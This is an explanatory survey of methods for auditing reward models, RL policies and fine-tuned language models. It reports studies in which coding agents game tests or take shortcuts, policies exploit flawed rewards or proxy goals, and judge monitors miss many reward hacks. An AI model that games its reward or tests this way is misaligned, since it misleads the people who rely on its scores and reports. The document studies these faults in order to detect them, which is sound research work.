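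How often the cue appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. The model often missed cues that appeared in nearly all or nearly none of the answers, and did best with cues of intermediate frequency. This is the main reason for the later rounds, because variation can introduce attributes that no sampled answer has. Each condition had only ten trials, so the results support the general pattern but not any particular recall figure. Five successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

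Wang and colleagues also compared the five-round search with a three-round version and with a single round that tested 320 attributes at once. For each, they added up the *R*(*A*) of the attributes that passed, giving less credit to any that resembled a stronger one already counted. Five rounds scored highest and one round scored lowest, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare.

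### Adding and removing the same behaviour

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repeated search with a small language model trained to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer reads two answers to the same prompt and lists behaviours that might account for the difference in reward. A rewriter then tests each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The researchers trained the explainer to favour explanations that passed both tests.

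For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o without such training reached 36%. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. Both tests count any change in the right direction, however small. In one example, removing an invitation for the user to say which kind of wave they meant lowered the score only from 4.63 to 4.31, and the explanation passed.

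Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature controls for the possibility that any rewrite raises the score, for example because the rewriter's prose is smoother. It doesn't control for length. If a reward model favours longer answers, adding any sentence will raise the score and removing one will lower it, so a placebo edit is useful here too.

He and colleagues also use a different stand-in for the intended objective. They treat a behaviour as a possible bias only if it passes both tests and comes from a pair of answers that the reward model ranked differently from people. They identified six biases from 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

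Human preferences are a more direct standard than a judge model, but people's disagreement with the reward model applies to the whole answer, not to one behaviour in it. If a reward model picks a wrong answer with clear headings over a right one without them, the headings may pass both tests even though people objected to the factual error. GPT-5.5 made the final selection and may have removed such cases. The filter also cannot catch a fault that the reward model learned from people, except in pairs where people happened to choose differently.

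He and colleagues then tried to correct the biases. They took pairs with a known human preference, inserted a bias into the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep ranking that answer lower. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial cues, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data had a larger advantage over ordinary data on JudgeBiasBench, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced to cover 12 types of bias. The score rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the targeted data and to 70.1% with ordinary data.

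### Measuring faults that people already suspect

An auditor who already has a fault in mind can often test for it without a judge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 family, mostly on questions with known answers.

One test for length bias used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a correct one of about 480 words, and an incorrect one of about 180 words. A reward model without length bias should score the long and short correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa did so more often for the long correct answers. Several newer models did so more often for the short ones, and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length,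 and had apparently overcorrected.

All five models also penalised hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one, but all five did the opposite. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

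To test for flattery, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Their scores also depended on the correct option's position in a list and, weakly, on how closely an answer resembled the typical output of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues used white-box access to partly repair the simpler faults. For length, they subtracted a reward model's average internal activation on short answers from its average on long ones, then removed the part of each activation that lay along the resulting direction. Removing similar directions also worked for hedging and, in some of the models, for position. The average score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed; the largest drop was from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for flattery, because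 it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

Measurements like these are easier to interpret than the search results, since nobody disputes which maths answer is correct. However, they only catch faults that someone already suspects, and nobody would have written a test for triple spaces. They are also hard to extend to the open-ended requests people often give chatbots. A sensible audit would run the known tests first, then focus the search on topics without an answer key.

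### When the judge has the same fault

Wang and colleagues' search can't find a fault that the reward model and the judge share, however many prompts the auditor tests. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which language models acting as judges penalised expressions of uncertainty while people did not. Suppose the reward model and the judge both had this preference, and the search proposed the attribute "states the answer without hedging". The reward model would score it highly, but so would the judge, and the search would discard it.

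The judge and the reward model probably share other biases too. *CARE* (2026) cites evidence that judges give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, even when these are irrelevant. Two models can also agree because they share training (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026). A stronger judge may not solve the problem, since *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites a study in which more capable reasoning models had larger judging biases. An auditor can't count on a panel of judges either, because biases can compound when a system combines several judges (*CARE*).

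The overlap is only partial, though. Unsourced quotations and invented details might impress a biased judge, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version without them more than 80% of the time. The objection is a strong reason to distrust an audit that finds no unwanted preferences, but a weak reason to distrust one that finds some.

A positive result may come from a flaw in the judge rather than in the reward model. In answers to questions about the model's own consciousness, brief explanations in parentheses raised the reward by 1.5 to 2.2, but their win rate with the judge was only 0.26 to 0.39. Some readers would welcome those explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works for any two models that disagree, even if neither is strictly better. Their ten findings are therefore disagreements between Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people have to decide which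 model is right in each case. At 50 pairs per finding, that would mean reading 500 pairs, far fewer than it would take to find the disagreements by hand.

### Faults that a policy may never reach

A policy can only learn to exploit a fault if it sometimes produces the answers that trigger it. If it writes triple spaces in one answer in a million, it has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 training answers. Wang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, some of the biases they report may never affect a trained model. Fein and colleagues did not test whether policies learn to exploit the faults they measured.

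The objection is much weaker for other findings. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers to questions about made-up events. At that rate, 100,000 such answers would include about 1,600 with unsourced quotations, giving training many chances to reinforce the habit. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards of this kind help explain why RLHF can make language models more convincing when they are wrong. An auditor could rank findings by multiplying the reward an attribute adds by how often the attribute appears in the policy's own answers. The ranking would need updating during training, because a habit that is rare at first becomes more common as the policy learns it.

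At least one odd reward preference has affected a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal, used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, that favoured words for creatures such as goblins and gremlins. Language models occasionally write "goblin" unprompted, so training had examples to reinforce. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

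Tests on edited pairs can also miss a preference that matters in practice. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models showed no bias towards a keyword in paired tests, yet gave higher average scores to the biased answers during best-of-N sampling. Wang and colleagues considered comparing the average reward of natural answers with and without the attribute, which might catch this, but rejected the method because some attributes rarely appear in natural answers. If the attribute is common, an auditor with access to the policy can calculate the reward difference for both natural answers and edited pairs. If only the natural difference is large, the attribute probably accompanies something else that the reward model scores highly, and the auditor should look for that next.

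## Auditing policies trained by reinforcement learning

A classifier or reward model gives one output per input, so an auditor can change a cue and see whether the output changes. A policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects what it faces next, so an auditor can learn little about its objective from a single action. A simulated mouse that turns left in a maze may be heading for the cheese, or for the corner where the cheese usually is. An auditor can tell which only by watching a whole run in which the cheese is somewhere else.

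Competent behaviour can make the fault harder to notice. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner still avoids dead ends and takes short routes, so it looks well trained until someone checks where it is going.

A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training reward is sound, but in new situations the policy gets a low return under it and a high return under a proxy goal. The training reward and the proxy goal called for much the same behaviour during training. In *reward hacking*, the policy gets a high return by exploiting a flaw in the training reward, as the table-nudging Pinball player did. If an auditor moves the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse's score falls, but the Pinball player's score stays high.

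### A mouse that learns to seek the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the mouse to work out when goal misgeneralisation can occur. They call a level, meaning an arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese, *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. This is true when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the optimum on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, *C*.

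Their first theorem depends on how rarely training includes distinguishing levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on the distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops at some policy whose average return is within a small distance ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy-seeking policy. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there averages 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If the cheese is outside the corner in every maze after training, the first mouse's average drops to 0.

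The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it will happen. The second theorem describes a kind of training that would rule it out. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where *V* is the expected return under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret on any maze with the cheese elsewhere is 1. *Minimax regret* training pits the policy against an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret, so those rare mazes stop being rare. A policy that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε on average, whatever mix of the available levels it meets later.

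In experiments, training on randomly sampled levels produced misgeneralisation. The mice scored well on ordinary mazes but still earned a high return for the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. In the corner game, this misgeneralisation continued until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. When 1% of the training levels in the corner game were distinguishing, all the methods that searched for high regret produced mice that sought the cheese, while random sampling did not.

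### Choosing test environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues were studying how to train policies, so applying their results to audits is an inference. The main lesson is that an auditor shouldn't test a policy only on levels from the training generator. If a share *p* of those levels distinguish the two goals, the chance that *n* random levels include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs:

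| Share of levels that distinguish the goals | Random levels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seeing one such level may not be enough either, because a mouse that fails to reach the cheese once in 299 mazes could have got lost. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the auditor needs about 1,570 random levels for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten distinguishing ones.

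An auditor who suspects that a policy is seeking the corner rather than the cheese can build a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how far their mice had generalised by running them in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. Two such mazes are the equivalent of a counterfactual pair for a policy. The better-trained mice reached the cheese in a larger share of the positions where it was placed. The fault therefore varied in degree, and an auditor who tried only one new position could easily have missed or exaggerated it.

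Searching for levels with high regret is more useful when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular proxy, because it requires the intended reward but no guess about the proxy. The auditor runs the policy on a batch of levels, keeps those with the highest regret, makes small changes to them and repeats. Features that these levels share may suggest the proxy.

The changes must be able to separate the two goals. In the main experiments, the changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the search could only multiply distinguishing levels that random sampling had already found. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could separate the goals, one method prevented misgeneralisation even though the original generator produced no distinguishing levels. A language model could plausibly use general knowledge that cheese need not be in a corner to propose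 such changes, much as a general model proposes edits to photos.

Regret is also hard to measure, because the auditor must know how well the best policy would have done. One estimate uses the highest return recorded on the level. This estimate failed in a third game, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting too many. With so few chests, the mice rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimated regret was too low and one regret-based method did worse than random sampling. Calculating the best achievable return with a graph algorithm avoided the problem, but few real tasks have such an algorithm. An auditor could instead compare the policy with a skilled person or another policy.

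High regret doesn't prove that the policy has the wrong goal. A mouse that wanders aimlessly also has high regret, so the auditor should also measure the policy's return under the suspected proxy. High regret also doesn't mean that the policy does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a separate reference point, the value of leaving the environment with no agent in it. A mouse that sits in the corner has the highest possible regret but leaves the environment as it was. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the reference point, but not nearly far enough to be a catastrophe. An auditor with many high-regret findings could start with those below the reference point.

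### Test environments that don't work

An unsolvable level gives no information about the policy's goal, and models that write environments produce many such levels. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written websites could be completed within the allowed limit. Simple rule-based checks removed structural errors but missed faults that blocked the task. Many of the policies' apparent failures on the unchecked sites were caused by faults in the sites.

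*AutoEnv* (2025) reports that 65% of its model-written environments passed every check, at about $4.12 per environment. An auditor can therefore afford to generate a few dozen candidates and discard the broken ones. For a maze, a path-finding program can confirm that the mouse can reach the cheese. For a more open-ended task, the auditor should have a person or a different agent complete it before attributing a failure to the policy.

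### Offering a trained agent two objects

A policy trained to fetch a red cross might have learned to seek crosses, red things or only red crosses. A maze containing a black cross and a red ring can help distinguish these goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests of this kind on 298 agents. Each agent learned to navigate small mazes in one or two stages of training, with one object as the goal in each stage. Some mazes also had a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

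They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs per pair (27,600 runs per agent). They also counted runs in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which helps distinguish a changed goal from a lost ability to navigate.

Nothing in training had told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

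Pr(agent prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

the same form that developers use to train reward models. For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Among the agents trained without distractors, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An auditor therefore wouldn't need to test every pair to estimate an agent's preferences.

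Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the relevant feature. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could substantially change the final preferences. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole training history and consider earlier goals, as well as the features of the latest one, as possible sources of unintended objectives.

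Brown and Young also predicted preferences from the training history alone, using a simple model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order mattered in some cases but explained little of the overall variation. All the agents had the same network design and learned with the same algorithm, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The preference for shape in particular may not carry over to other designs.

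### Language models as readers of trajectories

Brown and Young used no language model, and their 24 objects came from a short list of colours and shapes. In a richer environment, somebody has to work out which objectives the policy might be pursuing. A language model can try to do this by reading *trajectories*, the records of what a policy observed and did in each run.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 explain the actions of agents in a simulated search and rescue. An engineer clears rubble from a building, and a medic treats the victims underneath. Agents with the "rescue" strategy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while agents with the "search" strategy explore every room first. GPT-4 received a description of the task and a sequence of the agent's observations and actions. A human expert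 marked 20 explanations for each condition.

The most informative cases were moments when both strategies led to the same action but were about to diverge. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 60% of these cases when the agent was rescuing and in none when it was searching. It assumed that an agent in a rescue task would rescue. An auditor that makes this assumption would describe what the developers intended and miss the proxy that the audit is supposed to find. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but the image-auditing agent SAIA also had more trouble with cues that went against expectations.

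Zhang and colleagues got much better results by first training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, to imitate the agent. For each action, they then gave GPT-4 only the rules that had led to it. If those rules checked for unexplored rooms and never for rubble, GPT-4 could infer that the agent was exploring. In the ambiguous searching cases, its accuracy at identifying the strategy rose from 0% to 90%, although it named the agent's specific goal in only 35%. The method needs named variables as inputs, so it wouldn't work directly on camera images. The agents also followed hand-written rules, which are easier for a decision tree to copy than a trained network's behavior.

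A convincing explanation is weak evidence that the model has described the policy correctly. In one study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next action much more accurately after reading explanations based on a decision tree than after reading those based on raw observations. Yet they showed no significant preference for the decision-tree explanations. Some knew that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy and still accepted it, because it could have been true of another agent. An auditor should judge a description by whether it predicts what the policy does in a new environment.

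Models can also misread the record. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) had a language model infer the structure of simple gridworlds from trajectories with uninformative labels. The model recovered the structure in every environment, but it often mistook the agent's position marker for scenery, and in one environment it usually confused the agent with the goal. Telling the model which marker represents the agent should reduce these errors.

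Comparing many runs is closer to the method that worked for classifiers. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a language model compared successful and failed runs of a fixed policy that searches for objects, then proposed measurable features of the environment that might explain the difference. The researchers kept a feature only if the policy's success rate differed enough between environments where the feature's value was low and those where it was high. A general model can therefore propose and test explanations for a trained policy's behaviour, but these explain where the policy fails, not what it pursues. To look for proxy goals, an auditor could apply the same procedure to where the policy ends up instead of whether it succeeds.

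The evidence for different steps of a policy audit thus comes from different systems. Brown and Young measured the goals of trained policies, but without a language model. Zhang and colleagues had language models describe goals, but only those of scripted agents. The full loop, in which a general model proposes a proxy, builds an environment to test it and revises its hypothesis, comes from work on image classifiers such as the suit detector. Applying this loop to trained policies is a reasonable extrapolation, but its recall on them is unknown.

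### When the score itself is wrong

Searching for high regret doesn't help with reward hacking if the auditor calculates regret from the flawed reward, because the policy that exploits the flaw best will have the lowest regret. So the auditor has to test the reward function as well as the policy.

An *evaluator stress test* does this by removing something that an exploit needs but proper performance does not, such as a bug in the simulated physics. Suppose an auditor disables nudging in Pinball, and one policy's score falls from 100 to 15, while the score of a player who uses only the flippers falls from 60 to 58. The first policy's score depended on nudging. The second player is a control, because a change that made the whole game harder would have lowered both scores substantially. As with edited text, the auditor has to check that the change left the real task intact.

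Another warning sign is a training score that rises while an independent measure of success does not. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general model that handles images and text judged whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut, and it often gave credit too early. The policy learned to collect that credit, and its reward rose during training although it never completed the task. The researchers could see this because the simulator recorded true success. Without such a record, an auditor needs people or a judge model to inspect a sample of runs.

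### Judges of coding agents

Most recent evaluations of such judges concern coding agents, language models that write and run programs over many steps. Developers often reward these agents for passing automated tests, so an agent can earn the reward by altering the tests or writing code that handles only the tested cases.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks that include an optional shortcut. The tasks are in effect distinguishing inputs for reward hacking, since an agent can either do the work or cheat. Two judge models examined each run's file activity, calls to the scoring program, final code and recomputed scores. By their verdicts, the seven agents' average rates of reward hacking ranged from 21% to 76% of runs. A prompt with a rule about validity lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38% but made little difference to some other agents.

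These rates depend on the judges' accuracy, which varies widely across studies. On unambiguous programming-contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as a hack and missed no known hacks. *EvilGenie* predicts that judging will be harder in larger codebases. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model only the task description, the agent's trajectory and the official result. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than chance. The trajectory shows what the agent tried, but a judge may also need the scoring program's code to determine which attempts could affect the score, and a record of the outcome to determine whether they did.

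*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models detect reward hacks in 517 model-written coding trajectories that human engineers had checked. 249 trajectories were clean, and the rest contained hacks of 54 types. The models were scored by macro F1, which measures accuracy on the hacked and clean trajectories separately and averages the two. Coin tosses would score about 50%, and calling every trajectory clean would score about 33%. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read trajectories one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no clean trajectories but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points with groups of ten.

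Judges were best at recognising mechanical hacks, such as edits to the tests, and worst at hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had disclosed what it was doing. Adding judges might not help much, since the three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time. An auditor would probably gain more by showing one judge several runs together, including clean ones, since detection improved as the share of clean runs in a group rose.

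A judge that gives a suspicion score also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) set the threshold separately for each judge and environment, because judges use different parts of the 0–10 scale. Setting it this way requires runs whose correct label is known, which an auditor of a new environment won't have. The auditor could get them by planting an optional shortcut in the environment, as *BAITBENCH* does, and having people label the resulting runs.

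## Comparing what a model does before and after fine-tuning

The auditor of a fine-tuned language model often has a working copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which the auditor of a cow detector lacks. The auditor can set aside any odd behavior the earlier model already had, since fine-tuning didn't cause it, and focus on what the training changed. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of all one million. Researchers call the approach *model diffing*. They can compare the two models' answers or, with white-box access, their activations and weights.

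In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team showed how access to the earlier model can help an auditor. They altered a model's answers to use the opposite of its normal Python indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An auditor that could question both versions reported the change in indentation but missed the connection with animals. An auditor that had only the altered version reported that the model named nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby", which was probably true but unrelated to the alteration.

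The comparison doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. If a company fine-tunes a model to answer billing questions, the differences may include both the short answers it wanted and a new tendency to invent refund policies. Some of these changes are hard to anticipate from the training data. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term "side-effect misalignment" for harmful changes that the data do not explicitly teach, and notes that they can be seen only by measuring the model before and after fine-tuning.

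### From 1,000 pairs of answers to a list of differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash read both answers and listed how they differed. A program then replaced the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" would count as the same kind of difference, and grouped similar differences. Gemini summarised each group in a sentence. The program attributed the behaviour in each summary to the model named in most of the group's original entries, and dropped the group if that majority was below 65%.

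Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the judge. It read a prompt, the two answers in random order and a proposed difference, such as "gives shorter answers", without being told which model the difference was supposed to describe. It chose the answer that fitted better, or neither. Kempf and colleagues used these verdicts to discard differences that failed on the original pairs, then tested the rest on 500 prompts that had played no part in the search. They calculated two figures:

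frequency = (right + wrong) / *n*

accuracy = right / (right + wrong),

where *n* is the number of pairs, "right" counts those in which the judge picked the expected model, and "wrong" counts those in which it picked the other. A judge that guessed would have an accuracy of 50%.

They judged each difference by whether it holds up on new prompts, whether it is interesting, and whether it is at a useful level of abstraction. For example, "uses the character | more often" is too narrow and "gives better answers" is too vague. Three language models rated each difference from 1 to 5 on the last two criteria.

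Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one based on a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. In this version, a separate language model reads both sets of answers, and the autoencoder's features show which patterns are more common in one set. One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and another used two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one stable and one a preview. These are some of the differences found:

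| Difference | Found by | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | Autoencoder | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 |
| Gemini preview uses tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.00 |
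| Gemini preview uses headings and distinct sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% | 1.00 |

The autoencoder and the language model scored similarly overall on accuracy, frequency and interest. The autoencoder was somewhat more accurate on the Gemini releases (72.3% against 63.4%), where the differences were subtler. The language model's descriptions were more abstract, and the judge usually rejected fewer of them. Only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut Qwen's average answer from 496 tokens to 68 (a token is a word or part of a word). An auditor could reasonably start with the language model, since it needs no autoencoder and its descriptions are easier to act on.

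The same model proposed the differences and judged them, so some errors could have passed both steps. Kempf and colleagues checked a few findings by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, which fits the judge's figures well. The perfect accuracy for harmful advice comes from only 17 pairs (3.4% of 500), so the true accuracy could be as low as 80%.

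### Testing a difference seen on 20 prompts

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts, and a language model that has read both versions' answers to 20 prompts reports that the new version apologises more. The new version apologised on 12 of the prompts and the old one on 5. Those totals don't settle how strong the evidence is, because both versions answered the same prompts. As in McNemar's test, only prompts on which the two behaved differently count, and several splits fit the same totals:

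| Only new apologises | Only old apologises | Both | Neither | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, nine prompts separate the versions, and they split eight to one. If each were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 20/512, or 0.039. That would pass the usual 5% threshold if the auditor had set out to test only apologies. But the language model picked apologies, out of everything that might have differed, after reading these same answers. If it had proposed ten differences, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.005.

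To test the claim that the fine-tuned model apologises more often, the auditor writes it down, including what counts as an apology, and draws 100 new prompts from the same source as before. Both the original and fine-tuned versions answer them, and a judge labels the answers without knowing which version wrote each one. Suppose the fine-tuned version apologises on 48 prompts and the original on 30. On 28 prompts only the fine-tuned version apologises, and on 10 only the original does. The exact p-value is 0.005, so the claim would pass even if the auditor had tested five claims on the new prompts and set the threshold at 0.01.

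The gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 18, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 30. This is normal, because differences that attract attention are often partly due to luck. The auditor should report the 18-point gap. Another 20 prompts would usually have been too few to confirm a gap of that size.

When an auditor tests many differences, some will overlap, as apologies and longer answers probably do. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which studies patterns in a single model's errors, accounts for this by applying the same random shuffle of the errors to every pattern it tests, which keeps the overlaps intact. For two models, an auditor could randomly swap which answer counts as "new" on each prompt and recalculate every difference after each round of swaps.

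### Side effects of three kinds of training

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used this kind of testing throughout their search. They grouped prompts by topic. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed one difference between the two models. A judge then read single answers to other prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scored how well each fitted the description of one model or the other. Pope and colleagues accepted the difference if the scores separated the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They used all answers to a given prompt either for proposing differences or for testing them, never both, because near-identical answers in both sets would make a difference look replicated.

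They first instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The search recovered the persona in every run. They then applied it to three real changes. The counts are averages over three runs:

| Change | Accepted, of 135 (personality and values) | Accepted, of 50 (prompts about people and groups) | Accepted, of 15 (common misconceptions) |
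|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The edited model shows why a developer would want such a search. The edits targeted ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. It also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

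A difference is accepted if its description helps a judge tell the models apart, but parts of the description may still be false. Many descriptions combined several changes, so a description could be accepted because only part of it was accurate. A language model also condensed the accepted differences into broader themes, including the one about harm and deception, and Pope and colleagues did not test these themes separately. An auditor should split up a combined description and test each claim that matters.

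### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can reveal a change only if some of them trigger it. Google DeepMind's "diffing agent" therefore writes its own prompts. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as suggesting names for a pet hedgehog. Over ten turns, the agent can send any prompt to both models and receive up to five answers from each. Its instructions are to explore widely, form a hypothesis about what differs and when, look for prompts that disprove it, and assume that the models are identical until the evidence is strong. It then reports one difference or none.

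The team ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each pair:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. The two also chose different algorithms for Fibonacci numbers, and only Gemini 3 Pro put emojis in enthusiastic scripts and diary entries.
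- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. The older model also ended every answer with a blank line and often followed its code with the same heading.
- Gemini 3 Flash met exact length limits that Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed, but its short stories about brave professionals always had male heroes, many of them called Elias Thorne. The two also read some unindented Python code differently.

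These pairs are successive releases, not one model before and after a single round of fine-tuning, so the findings can't be traced to a particular stage of training. The team reports that the findings held up in spot checks, but some of the agent's wording is stronger than a short run can support. For example, the agent wrote that Gemini 3 Flash meets exact limits every single time, but 50 successes in 50 attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

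To measure recall, the team gave one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The agent earned half a point for naming the behaviour and half for naming the condition, with partial credit for a narrower version. It was better at finding behaviours than conditions, though it sometimes found both. In the French case, it estimated the cutoff at about 175 to 180 characters, which is close to 30 words. It is likely to have more trouble with conditions that none of the 50 starting requests meet, such as a prompt with spelling mistakes, because it has to come up with those itself.

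### How many findings are false

The Google DeepMind team also ran the agent on two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was an error. The team describes the false positive rate as low and expects it would fall substantially if one agent proposed differences and another checked them. Any auditor can repeat this test on identical models, which *AuditBench* does not include.

A low rate of reported differences between identical models doesn't guarantee that most findings on a real pair are true. If the agent reports a difference in 10% of runs on identical models, fifty runs would produce about five false findings. Those five would hardly matter in a comparison of two generations of Gemini, where nearly every run finds a real difference. But if comparing a model before and after light fine-tuning yields only ten findings, half of them could be false.

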